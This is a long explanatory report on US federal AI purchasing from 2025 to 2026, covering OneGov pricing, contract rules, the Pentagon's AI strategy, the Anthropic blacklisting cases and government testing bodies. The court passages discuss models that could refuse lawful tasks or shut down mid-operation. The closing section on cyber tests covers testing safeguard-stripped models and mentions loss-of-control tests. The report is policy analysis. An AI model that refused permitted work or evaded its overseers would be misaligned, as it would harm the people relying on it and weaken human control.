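The OpenAI and Anthropic offers ended in the autumn of 2026, after short extensions. Under the new agreements, agencies pay for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which average about three-quarters of an English word. GSA says the OpenAI deal runs for 27 months from 1 October, with no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month.

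If an agency uses *T* million tokens a month at a list price of *p* dollars per million, and the discount is *d*, then:

annual bill = 12 × *p* × *T* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, both companies charge a list price of $5 per million tokens, and their models need the same number of tokens for the same work. An employee who has a few long documents summarised each working day might use a million tokens a month, while an engineer who runs coding agents, which reread files and work for hours at a time, might use 100 million.

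| | All 10,000 only chat | 9,000 chat and 1,000 use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 10 billion | 109 billion |
| Introductory offer | $1 a year | $1 a year |
| OpenAI, 50% off | $300,000 a year | $3.27 million a year |
| Anthropic, 40% off | $360,000 a year | $3.92 million a year |

By Ask Sage's figures, ordinary licences for 10,000 people would cost $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year. Paying by the token is therefore much cheaper than buying licences for an agency whose staff only chat, but costs about the same once a tenth of them use agents. The 1,000 agent users account for 92% of the bill in the second case, and if they doubled their use, the OpenAI bill would rise to $6.27 million.

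Such bills are hard to forecast. Gartner and Forrester, two research firms, have both warned about this, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Gartner complains that suppliers do not make clear how they count and charge for tokens. Federal agencies have a particular difficulty because the law forbids officials to spend more than Congress has given them, so an office that underestimates its use has to cut people off or find the money elsewhere before the year ends. GSA sensibly advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption regularly, though a limit low enough to protect the budget may also stop the most productive users.

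### Did the low prices make agencies dependent?

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, thought the companies wanted agencies to build their work around one product so that they could not leave when the price rose from a dollar a year to "a million dollars a minute". Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, makes a more careful version of the argument in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. She thinks agencies can technically change products, but habit stops them from doing so. By the time a promotion ends, staff have stored projects in the tool and arranged their work around it, and the agency has lost much of its bargaining power.

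GSA's *OneGov IT* says the programme does not create lock-in, because agencies can still choose other products. That does not answer Tillipman's concern about the cost of switching. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replies more convincingly that an agency paying full price for a licence would also have to pay to integrate and maintain the product, so those costs are not a hidden charge for the discount.

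The illustrative bill gives a rough idea of how much dependence could matter. Suppose the agency with 1,000 agent users has settled on Claude, and that moving to ChatGPT would cost $2 million in retraining and rebuilt software. The move would save about $650,000 a year, so it would take about three years to pay for itself. That is longer than OpenAI's agreement lasts, so the agency would stay with Claude and pay the extra. But if Anthropic doubled its price, the move would pay for itself in about five months. This much dependence would let a supplier charge a premium, but a far smaller one than Horton feared. An agency that had connected a model to its case records and payment systems would have to spend more to switch, so its supplier could charge more.

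The renewals so far have gone better than the critics expected. GSA obtained discounts lasting more than two years without promising to buy anything, probably because several companies still wanted the business and some were still charging pennies. But the agreements as announced fix a percentage off the list price, which the supplier sets. An agency could get its full discount and still pay more if list prices rose or newer models used more tokens for the same task.

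*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI offers with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave agencies after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s. Dudley had reported for ProPublica that many agencies went on to pay Microsoft for upgraded products they had first received on trial. The Department of Transportation has since chosen Google's office software under a five-year contract worth $89 million, or roughly $350 a year for each of some 50,000 workers. Executives at Google and Carahsoft said OneGov savings had made the contract possible. The price may be good, but once a department has moved its email and documents to one company, switching will be much harder than giving up a chatbot it has tried.

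An agency might also lose a model for reasons other than price. In 2026 the administration tried to ban Anthropic's products across the government because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but a judge ruled the attempt unlawful. An agency that can run the same work on a second model is protected against both risks.

### USAi

GSA's USAi platform makes a second model easier to use. It opened in August 2025 and builds on a chatbot GSA had made for its own staff. Officials can use it to chat with models from several companies, write code and summarise documents. According to GSA, managers get dashboards showing how much their staff use it, and agencies can compare models' strengths and weaknesses before they buy one. A benefits office could, for example, give the same 50 anonymised letters to three models and have its caseworkers mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them.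 Staff who work through USAi also have less to relearn when their agency changes models.

USAi was free for its first year. In September 2026, GSA began to charge "a platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". GSA did not answer questions about the size of the fee, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argues that agencies still get good value because GSA does "most of the boring work". He says in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026) that USAi spares them months of security authorisation and a series of separate pilots in which each office solves the same problems.

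That seems a good reason for a shared platform, particularly for small agencies without their own engineers. Agencies can now order most of the same models directly without a fee, so their willingness to pay one for USAi will show whether they agree. GSA made USAi available to every federal agency, but neither its launch announcement nor its price list gives the number that use it. Palmer also gave no measurements to support the claim about saved months.

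### Access, use and benefit

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through OneGov. These orders gave access to about 3.4 million people, which is close to the size of the whole federal workforce including the armed forces. OpenAI reports more than a million users, but this includes state and local governments. Neither figure measures how often people use the products, so both are weak evidence of how much agencies' work has changed. GAO's count of projects is a better guide to the trend before OneGov. Eleven agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

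GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. Divided among the 3.5 million employees it now counts as having access, that is $400 each, close to what a year's licence would cost at the top of Ask Sage's range. GSA did not show how it calculated the total, but judging by the amount per employee, it seems to have compared its prices with the cost of buying almost everyone a product at full price. Few agencies would have done that. For the rest, the saving is a discount on something they did not previously buy, and its value depends on what staff do with it.

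Evidence on that is thin. OpenAI announced its dollar offer by citing a Pennsylvania trial in which 175 state employees estimated that ChatGPT saved them an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. That is several times what British officials estimated for Copilot, though it counts only days of use, and both figures are users' own estimates. A federal agency could get better evidence at little cost by giving accounts to a randomly chosen half of a large office for three months, then comparing how many cases each half closed and how many of its decisions were later overturned. Universal access at a dollar made such a trial harder because it left no group without the tool.

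### The rules for buying

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for how agencies use and buy AI. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda. M-25-21 covers use and replaced M-24-10, from the Biden administration; M-25-22 covers buying and replaced M-24-18. An agency that wants a tool to help decide disability claims, for instance, now has to go through these steps:

1. It decides whether the use is "high-impact" under M-25-21. A use counts if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety, as a decision on a disability claim would.
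2. For a high-impact use, it tests the system in advance, writes an impact assessment, trains the staff who will use it and keeps a person able to step in. It also monitors the system and gives people a way to appeal. Since April 2026 an agency has had to stop using a system that falls short, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.
3. It writes the contract according to M-25-22. The supplier may not train its commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The terms should also make prices clear, let the agency move its data elsewhere, and require notice before the supplier adds new AI features.
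4. If the product is a large language model, it collects documents showing that the model meets the "unbiased AI" requirement.
5. If it buys through GSA, the contract may also need GSA's own AI clause.

Much of this survives from the Biden memoranda, including the chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses and limits on training with government data. The main changes are in the protections. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. For AI that affected rights, it required agencies to look for discrimination and, where practicable, to let people opt for a human decision. M-25-21 merged the categories and dropped those two duties.

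M-25-22 also directs agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one supplier. It applies to tenders issued from October 2025, so the first AI offers under OneGov came shortly before it took effect. The timing was unfortunate because an agency has the most power to negotiate good exit terms before its staff start using a product.

### The "unbiased AI" requirement

In July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The second principle also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the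 user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the budget office explained in M-26-04 how to apply the order. Agencies were to ask suppliers for items such as an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known weaknesses, and a way for users to report bad answers. They could ask for more when the risk was higher, including the results of bias tests. Suppliers did not normally have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

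On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers how to comply. The memo, from John Tenaglia, who oversees contracting policy, supplies three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office that wants the model uses the first to record which documents it needs. The other two provide wording for the invitation to bidders and for the contract. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the Pentagon may adapt the language to the risk of the purchase. The guidance allows for a reseller knowing less about a model than its developer does.

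Agencies can test the first principle by scoring a model on factual questions, much as NIST scored speech recognisers. The second is harder to test because there is no agreed list of neutral answers. A tester can ask a model to argue for and against the same policy and compare the quality of the replies, but someone first has to choose the policies. The order names only one side's "dogmas", so an official who follows it closely might mark down a model for a well-supported statement about discrimination, which would conflict with truth-seeking. Agencies can avoid the worst of this problem by asking suppliers for documents, but they then learn mainly what the supplier chose to test.

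### GSA's contract clause

GSA published a draft AI clause for its contracts in early 2026. After suppliers objected, it issued a revised version in June and took comments until 3 August. FedScoop reported that AI companies and procurement experts at a public hearing on 14 July at George Washington University's law school said the revision was still too vague and inconsistent with commercial contracts. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, found contractors somewhat more positive about the revision than about the first draft.

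More than 75 written comments followed. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, said it was irrational to hold it responsible for models it did not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers that someone who publishes a free model may never see government data or have a government contract, so the draft's obligations could exclude open models altogether. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, also quotes a contractors' coalition that said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

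Both companies had a point, but if neither the platform company nor the developer is responsible, the agency bears the whole risk of a product it cannot inspect. The platform company chose the model and signed the contract, so it can reasonably be asked to check the developer's record and replace a model that fails, even if it cannot promise how the model will answer every question.

GSA settled on something close to this at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes below.

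| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Subcontractors | Duties depend on their role | Duties apply only if they handle government data |
| Main contractor | "Due diligence" over developers, operators and others | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
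| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or an office tool with a language model in it. It usually doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. A contractor must report a significant loss of safety or accuracy within seven days and a material breach of the clause within 72 hours. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, it can charge the contractor for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or about $820,000 on the illustrative $3.27 million bill.

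GSA also now protects information about how the government uses a model, an idea close to one Tillipman suggested at the July hearing. For example, a record of 200 questions from an agency's lawyers about one company could reveal an investigation, even if no single question is secret. The restriction has a drawback, because suppliers want such records to improve their products and detect misuse. Tillipman thinks the new definition makes the boundary clearer.

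*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that she greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with "Hallelujah". Contractors must still supply documents on the "unbiased AI" principles if asked, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but says she does not know what that phrase means. Because the government can also suspend a model at any time, an official could use an undefined fault to pressure a supplier. A published test set and a pass mark would make that harder.

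Developers of open models got only part of what they wanted. Contractors need not pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to a model if its code, training data and weights are all public. Most of the strongest open models don't qualify for this exemption because only their weights are public.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a change that GSA can make to its own purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and that GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. GSA has not set a date for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

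## 2025 to 2026: the Pentagon and the terms on which it buys AI

By mid-July 2025, a few weeks before GSA announced its first one-dollar chatbots from some of the same companies, the Pentagon's CDAO had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years and was meant to spread AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute that followed. The four deals were other transaction agreements for prototypes. The Pentagon would pay only for work it ordered, so it had not committed to spending the combined $800 million.

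### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff use these companies' models through GenAI.mil, an internal website that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon then arranged to add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By July 2026 the site had almost 1.7 million users, and more models were planned, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

That is more than half of the department's three million military and civilian staff, which is impressive for a service about seven months old. But as with OneGov, the count does not measure how often people used the models or whether their work improved.

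### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo that Hegseth issued on 9 January. He named seven lead projects:

- **Swarm Forge** brings elite combat units together with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles, including strikes.
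- **Ender's Foundry** builds simulations for preparing against enemies that use AI.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** is supposed to make deterrence more responsive, though the memo gives little idea of how.
- **GenAI.mil** is to offer leading models to all staff, at every level of classification.
- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build AI agents for office work quickly and securely.

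Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the research and engineering chief. Each had six months to demonstrate something with its intended users. Involving users this early should help bridge the gap between prototype and regular use, known as the "valley of death".

Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how fast the projects deployed AI, how much people used it and what effect it had on military tasks. The results would largely determine later funding. Speed and use are much easier to measure than military effect, so managers may focus on them too much.

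Suppliers also had to move faster, because their ability to meet the 30-day target for new models became "a primary procurement criterion". The research chief was to hold monthly meetings of the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory rules. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" included security authorisation, contracting rules, and test and evaluation.

The case for adopting general-purpose models quickly is strong. A supplier may release a better model during the months that security authorisation takes, so staff would always be working with software that civilians, and perhaps an enemy, had already replaced. Hegseth also argued that the department would learn faster by putting tools in users' hands and correcting them within days. That works well for a tool that drafts memos, where mistakes do little harm and the user can see them, but a failure in software that recommends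 targets can kill people before anyone corrects it.

Legal critics of the memo object that it made oversight negotiable instead of the default. A programme manager used to have to show that a system had passed its tests, but can now ask a board to waive the requirement. The critics also point out that knowing which checks are safe to skip takes experience, and that the Pentagon's buying offices have been losing experienced staff to retirement, buyouts and job cuts.

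The Pentagon could test models and still meet the 30-day target by keeping a hidden set of military tasks ready and running it on every new model within days, much as NIST did with speech recognisers. Hegseth ordered benchmarks within 90 days for "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning, but he set no similar deadline for benchmarks of reliability.

### "Any lawful use"

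Companies that sell AI models normally attach a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with them. Hegseth wanted models without such limits on lawful military uses. He gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Under this term, only the law and the Pentagon's own rules limit what the military does with a model. The Pentagon also has to judge more of what the model is good enough to do. A developer's usage policy may forbid a use on moral grounds or because the model did badly at it in the developer's own tests. If the military sets the policy aside, its testers need to find such weaknesses themselves.

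### How the Anthropic dispute developed

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret projects. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce these limits technically, so it relied on the contract.

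In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief.

During these talks Michael learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and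 Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to what the department had done.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Or he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

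At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. But the following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

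### What each side argued

The Pentagon wanted elected leaders and the officers under them to make decisions about lawful military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it would not let a company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander with minutes to respond to an attack could not depend on such a call. More suppliers would make the problem worse, since a system built on four companies' models might have to comply with four usage policies.

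Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over the lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. An agency can lawfully buy location records from a data broker, for example, but few analysts would have time to go through millions of them. An AI model could turn the same records into an account of each person's movements. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's limits unacceptable.

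Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that Parnell had said in February the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore closer on the uses of AI than their public statements suggested, and disagreed mainly about who would decide borderline cases. For instance, the Navy has long had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a contract banning autonomous weapons would have to specify whether an AI version counted.

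Both positions were reasonable in a negotiation. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another company. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a danger to national security.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of the US military code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about hostile tampering with defence technology. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 Act can challenge the decision directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

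| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the company might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same kinds of act, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Was a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
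| Could it act before hearing from Anthropic? | No | Yes, because of the urgency |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 covered hidden acts such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract negotiation. The only written case against the company was a four-page memo by Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, although the department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief. Hegseth was required to consider less drastic measures, but Lin found no sign that he had.

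The government had also abandoned much of its technical argument by then. Michael had warned of back doors that might let Anthropic disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, but it based that claim heavily on the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

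Some of the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and in April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. These facts do not prove bad faith, since a government might accept more risk for an unusually capable product, but they make it harder to believe there was no time to hear Anthropic's side first.

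Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had already admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Its lawyers had told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. By then, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of dealing with it.

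### The majority and the dissent in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 Act to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stopped doing its job. Katsas accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting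 down unexpectedly" during an operation.

Katsas reasoned that even if Anthropic could not alter an installed model, it trains each new version and could make it refuse more, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Hegseth's 30-day target increases this dependence. The majority also allowed Hegseth to exclude Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It held that any error in notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the Pentagon later sent the company its evidence, considered its reply and still kept its decision.

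Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should have a similar meaning to the words listed alongside it in the 2018 Act, such as "sabotage", and so require a deliberately subversive and deceptive act. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

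The most serious problem with the majority's reading is that the technical risk Katsas described applies to all of Anthropic's rivals too, because every developer trains its new versions and outsiders can't fully inspect any of them. The majority could reply that a supplier that openly refuses some lawful uses has given the Pentagon a specific reason for concern. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before they use it. The majority did not think Hegseth had to rely on such narrower precautions.

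The different wording of the laws explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But it doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about speech. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Michael's repeated complaints about Anthropic's public statements. The majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Both accounts could be partly true, since the refusal and the public criticism came at almost the same time.

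### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Lin's ruling and a divided panel should make a rehearing more likely. In the meantime, the second designation remains in force.

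The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the case to end. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off them and expected to finish that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic may therefore not get the work back even if it eventually wins and the label is removed.

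### The terms other suppliers accepted

xAI accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work in February 2026. OpenAI announced a classified agreement on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's order against Anthropic, and later published part of the text. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not have them independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or its own policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. It also kept its own safety filters and runs the models in the cloud, where its staff can maintain them.

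The surveillance clause is fairly close to the limit Anthropic wanted. The weapons clause is weaker, because Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business, but his criticism has some merit, because a filter can miss a surveillance job made up of thousands of ordinary requests to sort records, none of which looks suspicious.

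Google signed a classified agreement in April on broadly similar terms. It reportedly states that Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations. Suppliers could therefore get some limits into their contracts as long as the Pentagon had final authority over what those limits meant.

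In June, Trump also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval, according to Constantin. The rule addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown and applies to every supplier, whatever its politics. It looks like a less drastic alternative to blacklisting a company, though it would not reveal a model that had learned in training to refuse certain tasks. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Pentagon had chosen the designation because it had to act quickly.

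### Maven becomes permanent

Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a small team working on drone video, has grown into the Pentagon's main AI software for command. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources, shows commanders what is happening on the battlefield and helps them direct forces. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a programme of record by the end of September, with the CDAO in charge.

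A programme of record has its own budget line, a responsible manager and money planned for several years. Few AI prototypes become one. Now that Maven has, the services can train people on it without wondering whether it will survive the next budget. But a permanent programme is also harder to stop, which strengthens Palantir's position when its contracts come up for renewal. Hegseth's strategy partly addresses this by requiring managers to document the connections between a system's parts well enough for another company to replace one without the main contractor's help. How much this protects the Pentagon will depend on whether Maven's managers enforce the requirement.

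### Who runs the Super Intelligence Office?

The public now knows less about who those managers are. The CDAO redesigned its website after becoming the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. Earlier versions of the leadership page had named other senior officials, but by late November it listed only the head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. Vincent reported, citing an anonymous source, that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven programme, only months after her appointment, and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who had replaced her.

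Stanley said the office's programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption. Its website may be temporarily out of date because of the reorganisation. The office may have security reasons for withholding some names, but it has not cited any. Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". An officer who finds a fault in the software can still report it up the chain of command, but a congressional aide asking about a failed strike, or a small company offering a better component, would find it harder to identify the person responsible.

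## 2023 to 2026: governments set up bodies to test AI models

In early 2023 no government had its own frontier model, and hardly any had a law written for such models. Training one already cost a company tens of millions of dollars or more, and legislators did not know which dangers to regulate. Officials could start testing models quickly with a few dozen good researchers. Governments could also contribute their security agencies' secret knowledge of nuclear weapons, pathogens and cyberattacks, which most AI developers are not allowed to see. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued that the state had to understand the technology before it could write sensible laws for it.

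Testing also suited the companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more joined in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised internal and external tests before release. A company that allows outside testing gives up little and can cite the tests when customers or legislators worry. Its freedom to stop cooperating has limited every testing body since.

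### From a taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said its parent department had one researcher with frontier AI experience when he arrived. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

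The Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute tests models, studies how to strengthen their safeguards, and advises the rest of government. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, partly by paying more than the civil service usually does.

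The institute at first struggled to get models because it had no power to demand them. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release, although they had appeared to agree to this at Bletchley. Access later improved. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law to make the companies' commitments binding and the institute more independent of ministers, but the government repeatedly delayed the bill.

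### Three names for the American centre

The US Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department placed the institute within NIST, whose staff had run DARPA's speech tests. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute models before release, and that autumn it tested two of those models jointly with the British institute.

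In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. Under Trump, its tasks have included comparing Chinese models with American ones. EY reports that on 5 May 2026 the administration announced new voluntary agreements under which several more developers would provide models before release. In autumn 2026 Trump renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence through his order on terminology.

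| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| First opened | 2023, as a taskforce | 2023 |
| Main tests | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities; safeguards; loss of human control | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities; Chinese models |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It is less than 0.4% of the White House's request for AI research in fiscal 2026. The difference matters because evaluations need expensive specialists, and a single long test can use a lot of computing power.

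### One test, from agreement to report

Suppose a testing body wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks.

1. The company and the testers sign an agreement that covers dates, confidentiality and who may see the results. The company usually keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers use it remotely. Ideally it also provides a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to hack gives no information about whether it could.
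2. The testers prepare tasks. A small one might be a program with a planted flaw that protects a secret string of text, called a flag. A large one is a cyber range, an imitation of a company's network with dozens of machines.
3. They then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They connect the model to hacking tools, write software that lets it plan and keep notes, and give it many attempts. A low score may otherwise reflect a lack of effort by the testers.
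4. A program scores the results. It checks whether the model found the flag or, on a range, how many steps of the attack it completed. Biology is harder to score, since nobody can let a model make a pathogen. Testers ask experts to grade its advice, or compare novices who use the model on a harmless laboratory task with novices who do not.
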